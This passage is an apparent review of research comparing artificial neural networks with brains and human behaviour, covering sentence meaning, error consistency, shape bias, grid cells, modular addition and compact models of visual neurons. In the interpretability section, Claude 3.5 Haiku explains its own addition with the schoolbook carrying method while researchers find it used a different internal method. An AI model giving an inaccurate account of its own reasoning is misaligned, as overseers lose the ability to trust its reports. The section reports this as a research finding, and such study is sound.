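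Thirty people read each sentence four times in a powerful fMRI scanner. Fodor and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the brain with four kinds of model. The first and simplest averaged the static vectors of a sentence's words, so it represented the original and the swapped sentence identically. The second kind was transformers, of which they tested five. The third represented each sentence as a graph of relations between its parts, and the fourth kept a separate vector for each role, such as the one who acts or the one who receives. Another 502 people rated how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning.

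Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model had a positive correlation with the language network, because most pairs differ in their words. These are the results for the 918 pairs that share most of their words:

| Model | Correlation with the language network | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of relations | 0.047 | 0.533 |
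| Separate vector for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The transformers treated swapped sentences as more alike than the brain did. The models that represented roles explicitly came closer to the brain. Fodor and colleagues had predicted most of this ranking before collecting the data, and they conclude that transformers don't combine words and structure into a sentence's meaning as the brain does.

The transformers do have information about who did what to whom, though. When Fodor and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, higher than any of the models in the table. They also used GPT-4 to identify the roles for their best model. So a language model can identify the roles correctly even when differences in role have little effect on its internal activity. Systems can give the same right answers and represent the information differently,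 as did the small networks that computed one function with different hidden distances.

The brain results should be treated with caution because even the best correlation, 0.070, corresponds to about 0.5% of the variance. People's own ratings of meaning also had almost no correlation with the brain data for these pairs, so a transformer's failure to match that data is weak evidence that its representations are unlike ours. On the ratings, which are much less noisy, the transformers came fairly close to the best model.

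Explicit roles also may not do as well outside such controlled sentences. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* that rule-based symbolic systems were adequate for narrow, well-defined problems but couldn't handle how much meaning depends on context in natural language.

### Convergence or human text

The similarity could come from a shared world, a shared task or copying from human text. Copying is a bigger concern for language than for vision. Photographs show a world that would look much the same if nobody had described it, but people write text, and researchers are comparing the models with people's brains. How people group things partly determines which words they use together, so a model can pick up that grouping from the text.

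Parra compared 19 models trained on text with three of similar design trained on protein sequences, using fMRI data from six people reading 243 sentences. Only the text models predicted brain activity, so the transformer design and a fill-in-the-blank objective aren't enough to produce the similarity. But all three explanations predict that result, since a protein model has learned nothing about the world people talk about, the task of understanding a sentence, or the habits of human writers. Parra also found that scores fell sharply when the models lost information about word order. This may show that sentence structure matters, as Parra suggests, but the sentences came from one of the experiments in which Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence position and length had a strong effect.

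The success of static word vectors is more informative, because these vectors are computed from which words appear near each other in text and don't process sentences. If they predict brain activity about as well as BERT does, much of the measured similarity doesn't require models and brains to understand sentences in the same way. It could come from word meanings captured by the statistics of human writing. Fodor's study also suggests this, because most of the match between transformers and the brain disappeared when the sentences shared the same words.

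Even so, convergence on a shared task could well explain some of the similarity, particularly the part that depends on context. Nobody trained these models to match brain activity, and listeners also have to work out what words mean and how they fit together. But all language comes from people, so researchers can't train a language model without human data, whereas vision networks can learn from unlabelled photographs. Comparisons with the language network are therefore weaker evidence for convergence than comparisons with the visual cortex, even where the similarity is well established.

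## Human and machine errors and similarity judgements

Behaviour is easier to record than brain activity, and researchers can collect thousands of answers from people and networks about the same images. Mistakes are better evidence than correct answers of whether two systems work alike, because two systems that each recognise 95% of a set of photographs must agree on at least 90% of them, however differently they work.

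### Missing the same images

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a statistic called Cohen's kappa to measure error consistency. It asks whether two systems get the same images right and wrong more often than their accuracies alone would predict. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and the errors are unrelated, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

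Suppose a person and a network each miss 20 of 100 images. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ depends on how many of the missed images are the same:

| Images that both miss | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |

κ doesn't fully correct for differences in accuracy. If a person misses 5 of 100 images and a network misses 30, κ can't exceed 0.22, even if the network's errors include all 5 images the person missed. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low consistency reported between people and networks.

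Those early figures were very low. On images that gave one object the surface of another, two people had an average κ of 0.331, while people and ResNet-50 had 0.068. CORnet-S's designers had presented it as the best model of the ventral stream because of its Brain-Score results. Despite its good score for neural prediction, its errors were no more human-like than ResNet-50's, with a κ of 0.066 between it and people. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so it made nearly the same mistakes as an ordinary network.

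High consistency wouldn't have settled the matter either, since different methods can produce identical answers, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge.

### Texture and shape

The odd images came from an earlier paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which used a program to combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's and 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the shape.

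The researchers then trained the same design on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. The network's share of shape answers rose to 81%. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training images.

Networks can classify many ordinary photographs with little information about shape. Those that could only use patches 9 pixels across, too small to show most shapes, still had the right label among their top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. When they were trained and tested on the repainted photographs, the figure was only 10%, compared with 79% for ResNet-50. This fits the contravariance principle, because the harder task removed a solution that people don't use.

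The size of the original difference is less certain. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they allowed all 1,000 ImageNet labels as answers, convolutional networks recognised the shape in 4% of the combined images and the texture in 21%. People also agreed much less about the textures in these images than about the shapes, so they may have favoured shape partly because they couldn't make out the texture.

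Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the texture covered the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. With texture smoothed away, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the images into a grid of 36 squares and shuffled the squares, which destroys local shapes, ResNet-50 kept 28%, a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62%, and people kept 76%.

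The two experiments measured different things, so their results can both be right. A network may recognise objects without texture when the shape is intact, yet still classify by texture when the two conflict. In both experiments, the older networks behaved differently from people, and changing the training narrowed the difference.

### Later models

By 2023, some models had closed the shape gap. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned image generators into classifiers. They added noise to a picture, had the generator remove the noise once for each possible label, and chose the label whose result was closest to the original. The table compares one of these generators, Imagen, with other networks. The last column averages over 17 sets of altered images, so it can't be compared with the 2020 figures.

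| Model | Shape answers | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with added noise | 78% | 0.18 |
| ViT-22B, a very large transformer | 87% | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 |

People's shape score averaged 96%. Imagen's errors were the most human-like so far, but they still fell well short of the agreement between people. The second row shows that a network can come much closer to people's preference for shape without making more human-like errors, although the noise also lowered its accuracy. The shape score also depends on how researchers describe the categories. CLIP gave 80% shape answers when they used one phrase per category and 57% when they combined 80 phrases.

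*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of 90 people and 52 networks on the 17 image sets. The best networks were more accurate than people on most sets. More accurate networks also made more human-like errors on five sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, but not on the other twelve. Adversarial training increased networks' preference for shape but made them more vulnerable to random distortions, and turning an image by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%.

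Most of the networks made similar errors to one another, whatever their design. The researchers suspected that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. In support of this, two networks of the same design trained on different images agreed less than two networks of different designs trained on the same images. Agreement between networks may therefore come more from shared training data than from a shared best solution.

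*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) updated the comparison with 45 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. On 80 silhouettes, 34 models were more accurate than the average person, but only four reached the average κ between two people, 0.489. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ, 0.589, while the later Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate but had a κ of 0.329. These scores are imprecise because they come from only 80 images, but there is no sign in them that errors become steadily more human-like as models improve. They do show that a model can now match people on this measure without any obvious attempt to make it do so.

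### The parts of an image that matter

Error consistency shows which images a system misses but not which parts of an image its answer depends on. Linsley and colleagues collected that information from people with a game called ClickMe, in which players highlighted the parts of a photograph they thought would help a network recognise the object. Different players marked similar areas, and these areas helped people recognise the objects more than merely eye-catching areas did.

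For each network, the researchers calculated how much a small change to each pixel would alter the network's decision, then correlated the resulting map with the human one. Among less accurate networks, the maps became more human-like as accuracy rose. The match peaked with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which captured about half of the variance in the human maps. It dropped steeply among more accurate networks, some of which relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. The same group found a similar decline in IT prediction.

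It also seems to conflict with Gokce and Schrimpf's finding that behavioural scores rise with scale. But those scores compare which objects networks and people confuse, and a network could confuse the same ones as people while using different parts of the picture.

High accuracy doesn't require this departure from people. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, found a trade-off between accuracy and human likeness across 84 networks. To overcome it, they developed "harmonization", which rewards a network during ordinary training for correct labels and for a map close to the human one. The harmonized networks were more human-like and more accurate.

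The improved maps are unsurprising, since the method trains for them. Harmonized networks also predicted IT activity better, according to Linsley and colleagues, and responded to misleading alterations more as people do. These results are more informative, because they suggest that the marked regions carry features that the visual cortex uses. But the maps show only where those features are, and a network could combine them into a decision quite differently from the brain.

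### Which category is mistaken for which

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes that error consistency also does not depend on which wrong answer was given. If a person mistakes a bear for a dog and a network labels the same image an oven, both answers are counted only as errors.

In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) studied the direction of mistakes. For example, people might call 6% of bears dogs and 4% of dogs bears, a difference of 2 percentage points, while a network might call 30% of bears dogs and no dogs bears, a difference of 30. For 16 categories under 12 kinds of distortion, the researchers counted how many of the 120 pairs were lopsided (breadth) and measured how large the difference was in those pairs (strength).

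| | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 4 points |
| Networks, all types | 54% | 14 points |
| Networks trained on a mixture of distortions | 58% | 2.5 points |

People had slight biases in many directions, while networks tended to give the same few answers for images from several categories, and those answers changed with the type of distortion. Training on distorted images brought overall lopsidedness into the human range, but it did so by weakening the biases, without making them widespread. Even CLIP and other networks with relatively human-like error consistency didn't show the human pattern.

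The result for strength is firmer than the result for breadth. Every individual had weaker biases than the standard networks. Breadth counts any difference, however small, so it rises with the number of answers collected, and individuals scored lower on it than the group did.

### Choosing the odd one out

Researchers can also compare people and networks on questions that have no correct answer. In the THINGS odd-one-out task, people see photographs of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854, and choose the one that belongs least with the others. The dataset contains about 4.7 million choices. To get a network's choice, researchers pair the two images that produce the most similar activity and count the third as the odd one out.

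In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues investigated which properties these choices depend on. They simulated choices from the activity of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and searched for a small set of dimensions that would reproduce them, as others had done for people. The human dimensions mostly concerned meaning, such as whether something is an animal or food. The network had some of these too, but visual properties dominated. A network can therefore often choose the same image as a person for a different reason.

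Du and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to language models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected 4.7 million choices from a text-only model and one that also processes images, and summarised the choices with 66 dimensions. Most of the dimensions were easy to interpret, and they grouped objects much as people do. The dimensions also matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. But the models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing about objects, so copying could explain much of the similarity.

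A model with a human-like organisation can still make many choices that differ from people's. Athreya and Malladi put 500 of these questions to their models, and the best, GPT-5.5, agreed with people's usual choice 56% of the time. Always picking the same position would have scored 39%, and people's own consistency limits the possible score to 86%.

### Fitting models to human judgements

Networks score much higher when researchers first adjust them to the human data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted a linear transformation of each of 20 vision networks' units to the THINGS choices, which requires a million weights for a layer of 1,000 units. Several networks then came close to the 68% noise ceiling in predicting human choices on new images, and no single network was significantly better than all the others.

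To test whether the best predictor would also be the right model, they used one fitted network to generate artificial "human" choices, with realistic noise, and then fitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch. The network that generated the choices should have predicted them best. With 4.2 million choices it did so less than 80% of the time, and with 100,000, a more typical number, less than half the time. Limiting the remixing made the right network easier to identify but lowered the prediction scores. Identifying the right model is even harder in real experiments, because the human visual system isn't among the candidates.

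In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues used human judgements to change vision networks. They observed that people organise objects at several levels, from breeds of dog up to living and non-living things, and that the networks capture some levels poorly. They trained a "teacher" network to imitate human odd-one-out choices, then used its representations to refine other trained networks. The refined networks matched human similarity judgements better, including a new set covering several levels, and their uncertainty was closer to people's. They also generalised better on standard machine-learning tests, including tests with unfamiliar kinds of images.

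This training aims for a closer match to human judgements, so achieving one can't show that the networks now work as people do. A pupil who copied another pupil's sums, mistakes included, would have perfect error consistency with that pupil without knowing how to add. The better generalisation is a real discovery. It shows that human judgements contain useful information about how objects are related, but a network could use that information through any mechanism.

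Human-like behaviour justifies predictions about how a system will answer similar questions. It is evidence about mechanism only when the likeness extends to things the training didn't target, such as errors on new kinds of images. Results on those tests are mixed. A few recent models match people's errors on silhouettes, but people often couldn't recognise Feather and colleagues' metamers, which shows how far two systems can diverge on images that don't look like photographs.

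## Circuits and learning rules examined directly

Prediction scores, steered neurons and shared errors all leave some doubt about whether networks and brains use the same mechanisms. In a few cases, though, researchers have worked out the steps of a network's computation and can compare them with the steps an animal or a person uses. Most of these cases involve narrow tasks, such as keeping track of position or adding two numbers.

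### Cells that fire in a grid

Burak and Fiete (2008) note in *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* that foraging rats keep an estimate of their position even without outside cues, which lets them return home in a roughly straight line. The rats update this estimate by adding each movement to it, a process called path integration.

Grid cells, which researchers discovered about 20 years ago in the entorhinal cortex, seem to be central to navigation. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular hexagonal lattice across the floor, whereas place cells in the nearby hippocampus typically fire at only one or a few. A rodent's grid cells fall into a handful of groups called modules, each with its own lattice pattern. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another.

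*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains that this arrangement suits path integration because each module can update without information from the others. In a simplified version, a rat walks along a corridor with numbered marks. One module has three cells and repeats every three marks, and another has five cells and repeats every five, with the cells in each numbered from 0. At mark 7, cell 1 is active in the first module and cell 2 in the second, because these are the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and by 5. If the rat moves forward four marks, each module moves four cells along, returning to cell 0 after its last cell. Cell 2 is then active in the first module and cell 1 in the second, which are the correct cells for mark 11.

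These eight cells distinguish 15 marks. Adding a third module of seven cells would let 15 cells distinguish 105 marks, while a code with one cell per place would need 105 cells.

The mechanism in the brain is also unusually well understood. Burak and Fiete designed a network by hand in which the rat's velocity moves a pattern of activity across a sheet of cells. In models of this type, cells tuned to both position and direction push the pattern along. Dorrell and Whittington report that such cells exist, and that estimates of their connections match the model. Mice with disrupted grid cells also perform worse on tasks that require path integration. Researchers can therefore ask whether a network trained to track its position learns the same mechanism.

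### Networks that developed grids

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units on this task. The units in a recurrent network feed back into one another, so it can carry information from one moment to the next. The network received a simulated animal's speed and direction and had to output the animal's coordinates. They added noise to the units, and penalised high activity to stand in for the energy that neurons use.

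Some units developed grid-like firing patterns, and others fired along a wall or in parallel bands, as some neurons in the entorhinal cortex do. The wall units appeared early in training and the grid units later, which roughly matches the order in young rats. But the grids were rectangular in a square arena, where a rat's grids are still hexagonal. Cueva and Wei suggested that rats raised in a single square room might also develop square grids.

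A DeepMind team reported hexagonal grids the same year. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a larger network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal which way the head is facing. They classed 129 of the 512 units in one layer as grid-like, and found similar proportions when they retrained the network 100 times. No grids appeared without regularisation, a constraint on training. The team mainly used dropout, which randomly silenced half the layer's units at each step.

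They also built the network into an artificial agent that searched for goals in mazes. The agent took shortcuts and outperformed an expert human player. The team expected silencing its most grid-like units to do more harm than silencing others. They report evidence that it did, so the agent was using those units, whatever their exact shape.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, doubted that these units were really grids. They found that the units scored no higher for hexagonal regularity than smoothed random noise. Their own networks produced much cleaner hexagons when unit activity couldn't be negative and the simulated place cells that the networks had to reproduce had a "centre-surround" form, with activity high at a preferred spot and suppressed in a ring around it.

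The reason lies in the mathematics of waves. Take a target cell on a line whose activity is a bump of width σ, minus a second bump that is twice as wide and half as high. Leaving out a constant, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency k in this target is

strength = e^(−σ²k²/2) − e^(−2σ²k²)

This is zero when k is zero and greatest when k is about 0.96/σ, so the strongest wave repeats about every 6.5σ. A network can reproduce the target efficiently if its units carry the strongest waves. On a floor, three such waves at 60 degrees to each other add up to a hexagonal lattice, and the requirement that activity not be negative favours that combination. Without the surround, only the first term is left, and it is greatest at k = 0, which corresponds to no repeating pattern.

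### Eleven thousand training runs

The explanation raises the possibility that the grids come from the target and have little to do with path integration. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs, targets and training settings. They concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, and counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit passed the threshold.

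Most of the networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grids. No grids appeared when the training target was a pair of coordinates or a set of plain bumps without a suppressed surround. Grids did appear with a particular centre-surround target, but a modest change in the target's width or a different set of random starting weights could eliminate them. The width also set the spacing of the grid, as the wave calculation predicts, so the spacing can't count as a discovery about the brain. Nearly all the networks with grids had only one module.

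Real place cells fire over areas of different sizes, and many fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target cells this variety, the networks tracked position just as well but the grids disappeared. They concluded that such models would almost certainly not have predicted grid cells if nobody had already known about them.

Sorscher and colleagues published a reply, which Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) describe and answer in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. Sorscher and colleagues objected to the suggestion of hidden fine-tuning and said that the unified theory already explained when grids fail to appear. They also presented evidence that the results were robust to the width of the target, and released code in which plain bumps produced lattices.

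Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the reply covered only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, while they had tested 8 to 20. The lattices in the new code were square and depended on heavy dropout and particular training settings. Without these, the lattices disappeared, but the network was no worse at path integration. They said they objected to the researchers choosing a target that contains grid structure and then presenting the grids as a natural result of path integration, not to fine-tuning itself.

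Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their 2023 paper. They call centre-surround outputs essential in the short summary, but mention only path integration and non-negative activity in the list of highlights above it. Neither side is neutral, since Fiete co-designed the best-known hand-built model of grid cells.

### What "emergence" means here

A feature emerges when it appears in a trained network without anyone having built it in. The 11,000 networks show that grid cells do not emerge from path integration alone, because the task has many solutions and most of them contain no grids. If grid cells had emerged this way, they would have been striking evidence that a shared task leads brains and networks to one solution.

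Path integration may still help shape the grids. Dorrell and Whittington, who have built models of this kind, point out that centre-surround targets without path integration produce grids in two orientations, 30 degrees apart, which brains don't have. Adding path integration aligns the grids. The two researchers don't think sensitivity to settings rules the models out, because the brain could have the right settings. They see a bigger problem in the targets, because plain bumps describe real place cells better than centre-surround ones do.

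Their review finds broad agreement that grid cells are a good solution when a system has to track position, tell many positions apart and keep its activity low and non-negative. If neurons are plentiful, simple place cells are still the best code under these requirements. Several grid modules appear only when neurons are scarce and training rewards the network for separating positions it might confuse, rather than those that are already distinct. This fits the contravariance principle, since adding demands removes the solutions without grids. But researchers found the right demands over a decade of adjusting models to fit a known answer. For example, *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) reports that hexagonal patterns depended on requiring a step in any direction to change the network's activity by the same amount.

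Even trained networks that develop good grids may track position by a different mechanism from a rat's. Dorrell and Whittington describe work showing that standard recurrent networks path-integrate using units that fire in parallel bands, with each set of bands tracking movement along one direction. The networks then build the grids from these bands, and can track position without the grid units. In the hand-designed model that matches the brain's wiring, the grid cells themselves do the tracking.

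A regression score didn't reveal any of this. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a 2021 study in which similar networks predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as activity from other mice did, although the networks had few grid cells and only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks whose activity had more dimensions scored higher, and suspect that this was because the regression had more independent signals to combine. They describe that evidence as preliminary.

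### Adding on a clock face

Each module in the corridor example adds steps and keeps only the remainder. This is modular addition, as on a clock, where seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. It has become a standard test case because a small network can learn it perfectly and researchers can then examine the network's internal workings.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer that added numbers modulo 113. They found that it places the numbers around circles and adds them by rotation. For example, on a clock with 12 numbers, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. The angles add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

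A network doesn't hold the angles themselves. It holds each number's horizontal and vertical position on the circle, which are the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them by multiplication:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

The point with cosine 0 and sine 1 is at 90 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and this one, so 3 gets 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 get 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, gets −1.

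With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's own score to tell them apart reliably. The network therefore uses several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently. On a circle where consecutive numbers are 14 times as far apart, the neighbours score only 0.71. Other numbers may score well on that circle, but only the right answer scores well on all of them.

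*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, reports a different method in very similar networks. It calls the rotation method the clock. In the pizza method, the network averages the positions of the two numbers instead of multiplying them. For 8 and 7, the average is the point (−0.68, −0.68). For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it is (0.68, 0.68). These points are on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line through it. The average of any other pair that adds up to 3 on the clock is also on that line. Each answer has its own line, like a slice of pizza, and the network's later steps identify which line the average is on.

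The method has a weakness that the clock method doesn't have. The numbers 4 and 10 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, which is on every line and can't identify the answer. With an odd number of values, as in these experiments, no pair cancels exactly, and a pair that nearly cancels on one circle may not on another. But the network's confidence still depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and researchers can use this to tell the methods apart.

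Both kinds of network start with the same circular representation and give the same answers, so neither reveals which method a network uses. The task is simple and has known solutions, yet small design changes, such as to the network's width or whether it could vary the weight it gave to each input, could change which method it learned. Some networks ran more than one method in parallel.

Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the differences are more superficial than they look. They say all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, the result that lets the remainders 2 and 1 identify mark 11 in the corridor. A prime number such as 113 can't be divided into equal groups, so the units respond to numbers that are almost evenly spaced. Each group of units narrows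 down the answer, and together they determine it. The theory predicts that the number of spacings needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and their experimental results matched this prediction.

The two papers are compatible. The clock and the pizza are different sequences of operations that carry out the same overall plan, so whether the networks converged depends on how finely one describes them, as with multiple realizability. The finer description matters for predicting which sums a network will do poorly on. The coarser one makes the resemblance to grid cells clearer, because both the networks and grid cells store a quantity as its position in several repeating cycles. But the resemblance may only show that this is an efficient way to store a quantity, and it doesn't extend to the wiring.

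### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A language model also combines partial answers when it does ordinary addition. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied one example in Claude 3.5 Haiku for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They approximated the model with a more readable network whose units, called features, each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They then traced which features influenced the answer, and checked the result by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

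When the model adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the sum. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" feed into a feature for a sum of about 92. Another route calculates the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table and leads to an answer ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together give the right answer without carrying a one from the units column to the tens.

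When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but it isn't the one they had found inside the model. They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain arithmetic by copying people's written explanations, but it developed its own method of doing arithmetic through training that rewarded correct predictions.

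The model's mechanism has some parallels in human arithmetic. Adults also estimate sums, and most know that 6 and 9 make 15 without working it out. The study compared the model with a method that schools teach, but did not measure how people add 36 and 59. It more firmly supports the conclusion that a model can fluently and correctly explain a procedure it didn't use, though people's accounts of their own thinking can also be wrong.

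The tracing method relies on a readable network that only approximates the model, and Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example here is also a single sum that a 2024 model did without written working, so it doesn't show how newer models calculate when they write out their steps.

### Small models of single neurons

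The networks that best predict the responses of neurons in the visual cortex are usually too large to understand. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to find out how small a model of a V4 neuron could be.

An earlier version, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023), describes the steps. The team recorded from V4 in three macaques over 44 sessions, with about 50 neurons and 2,000 images in each. They trained a large model to predict these responses. It fed the output of a middle layer of ResNet-50 through many small networks and averaged their outputs. Next they had the large model predict responses to 12 million more photographs, and trained a much smaller network to imitate its predictions for a single neuron. Finally, they removed the small network's filters (the sets of weights it applies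 to every patch of an image) one by one, as long as its predictions stayed good.

| Model | Share of explainable variance, median neuron |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with linear regression | 0.45 |
| Large model trained on V4 | 0.60 |
| Compact model, one per neuron | 0.55 |
| Small network trained directly on the recordings | 0.11 |

The large model has 60 million weights, while a compact model has roughly 12,000, about 5,000 times fewer. The typical compact model has 164 filters, few enough to show in one diagram.

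The team also tested the compact models on new images. Images designed to excite a particular neuron produced about 2.5 times its average response to ordinary photographs, and barely visible changes to a photograph raised or lowered the response as predicted. However, the models predicted that the designed images would work better than the best natural photographs, but the two worked about equally well.

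Cowley and colleagues found that the compact models for different neurons start with similar filters and differ mainly in how they later combine the filters' outputs, a step they call consolidation. They analyzed this step in a model of a neuron that responds to dots, and derived a hypothesis about the circuit that experimenters can test in the brain. Primates may have such neurons because eyes look like dots, as Neuroscience News notes in *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*. The published paper reports strong compression for V1 and IT as well.

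These results suggest that a V4 neuron processes a photograph in a much simpler way than the networks researchers have used to predict its response. That would also help explain why so many units in large networks have no counterpart in recorded neurons, since predicting the neurons doesn't require those units. But each compact model covers only one neuron, while the cortex needs millions of neurons working at once, and they also do other things. The models also leave 45% of the explainable variance unexplained, and explaining the rest may require more complicated models.

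A small model may still be wrong about how a neuron works, because the neuron could produce the same responses another way. The model shows only that a short computation is enough to produce most of them. The direct attempt to train a small network failed, so the compact models also depended on a large network that had learned to recognise objects. They are better seen as precise proposals about mechanism, which is more than most prediction studies offer.

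### Why backpropagation is hard to fit into a brain

Even if a trained network and a brain shared a circuit, that wouldn't show that they had learned it by the same rule. Nearly all the networks discussed so far learned by backpropagation, and neuroscientists have long doubted that brains could use it in its standard form.

The best-known difficulty is the weight transport problem. Suppose a hidden unit feeds an output unit through a weight of 0.5, and the output is too high by 2. Backpropagation multiplies 2 by 0.5 and assigns the hidden unit an error of 1, which determines how its incoming weights change. A computer program can look up the 0.5. But a synapse carries signals mainly in one direction, so the error would have to return through a separate connection, whose strength would have to keep matching that of the forward one as learning changed both. Nothing in the wiring of the cortex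 is known to ensure this.

Several proposals avoid the problem. In feedback alignment, for example, the return connections have fixed random strengths. If the return weight in the example were 0.3, the hidden unit would receive an error of 0.6 instead of 1, which is too small but still leads to a change in the right direction. A return weight of −0.3 would at first lead to a change in the wrong direction. In simulations, though, learning tends to adjust the forward weights until they agree with the return weights well enough for the errors to be useful.

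Another proposal is predictive coding, in which each brain area predicts the activity of the area below it, and neurons signal the difference between the predicted and actual activity. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that such a network can approximate backpropagation even though each connection changes only according to activity at its two ends. Other rules send no detailed error back, such as Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

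These proposals show that a brain could do something like backpropagation, but until recently few experiments had directly tested whether it does.

### Looking for error signals in brain recordings

In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if the brain sends errors backwards through its visual areas, those errors should show up in recordings. The group had already compared DINOv3's activity with brain recordings, and now they also calculated its gradients, the values that backpropagation passes from layer to layer to show how each layer should change. They used regression to predict brain responses from the activity and from the gradients, with fMRI from eight people and MEG from four. They repeated the main comparisons with seven other networks.

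The network's ordinary activity followed the order of the visual areas, as in earlier studies, and the match peaked sooner after the image appeared for early layers than for later ones. The gradients should have shown the reverse order in time, because backpropagation starts at the last layer and works backward.

| Question | If the brain used backpropagation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do gradients predict brain activity? | Yes | Yes, in all eight networks |
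| When do they match best? | After the ordinary activity | At the same time as the last layer's ordinary activity |
| In what order do the layers peak? | Last layer first | All together |
| Where do they match best? | Later layers in higher areas | A weak trend the other way |

Adding gradients to the ordinary activity also improved the predictions slightly, mainly in higher visual areas and from about half a second after the image appeared. Raugel and colleagues suggest that the brain may have a learning signal that resembles a gradient but doesn't follow backpropagation's sequence. They conclude that networks and brains may share representations but learn them by fundamentally different mechanisms.

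The positive regression result on its own isn't evidence that brains use errors to learn. A gradient is calculated from an image, so it contains information about that image, and regression can use this information even if the brain computes nothing like a gradient. For example, gradients may reflect how unusual an image is for the network, and unusual images may also hold people's attention for longer.

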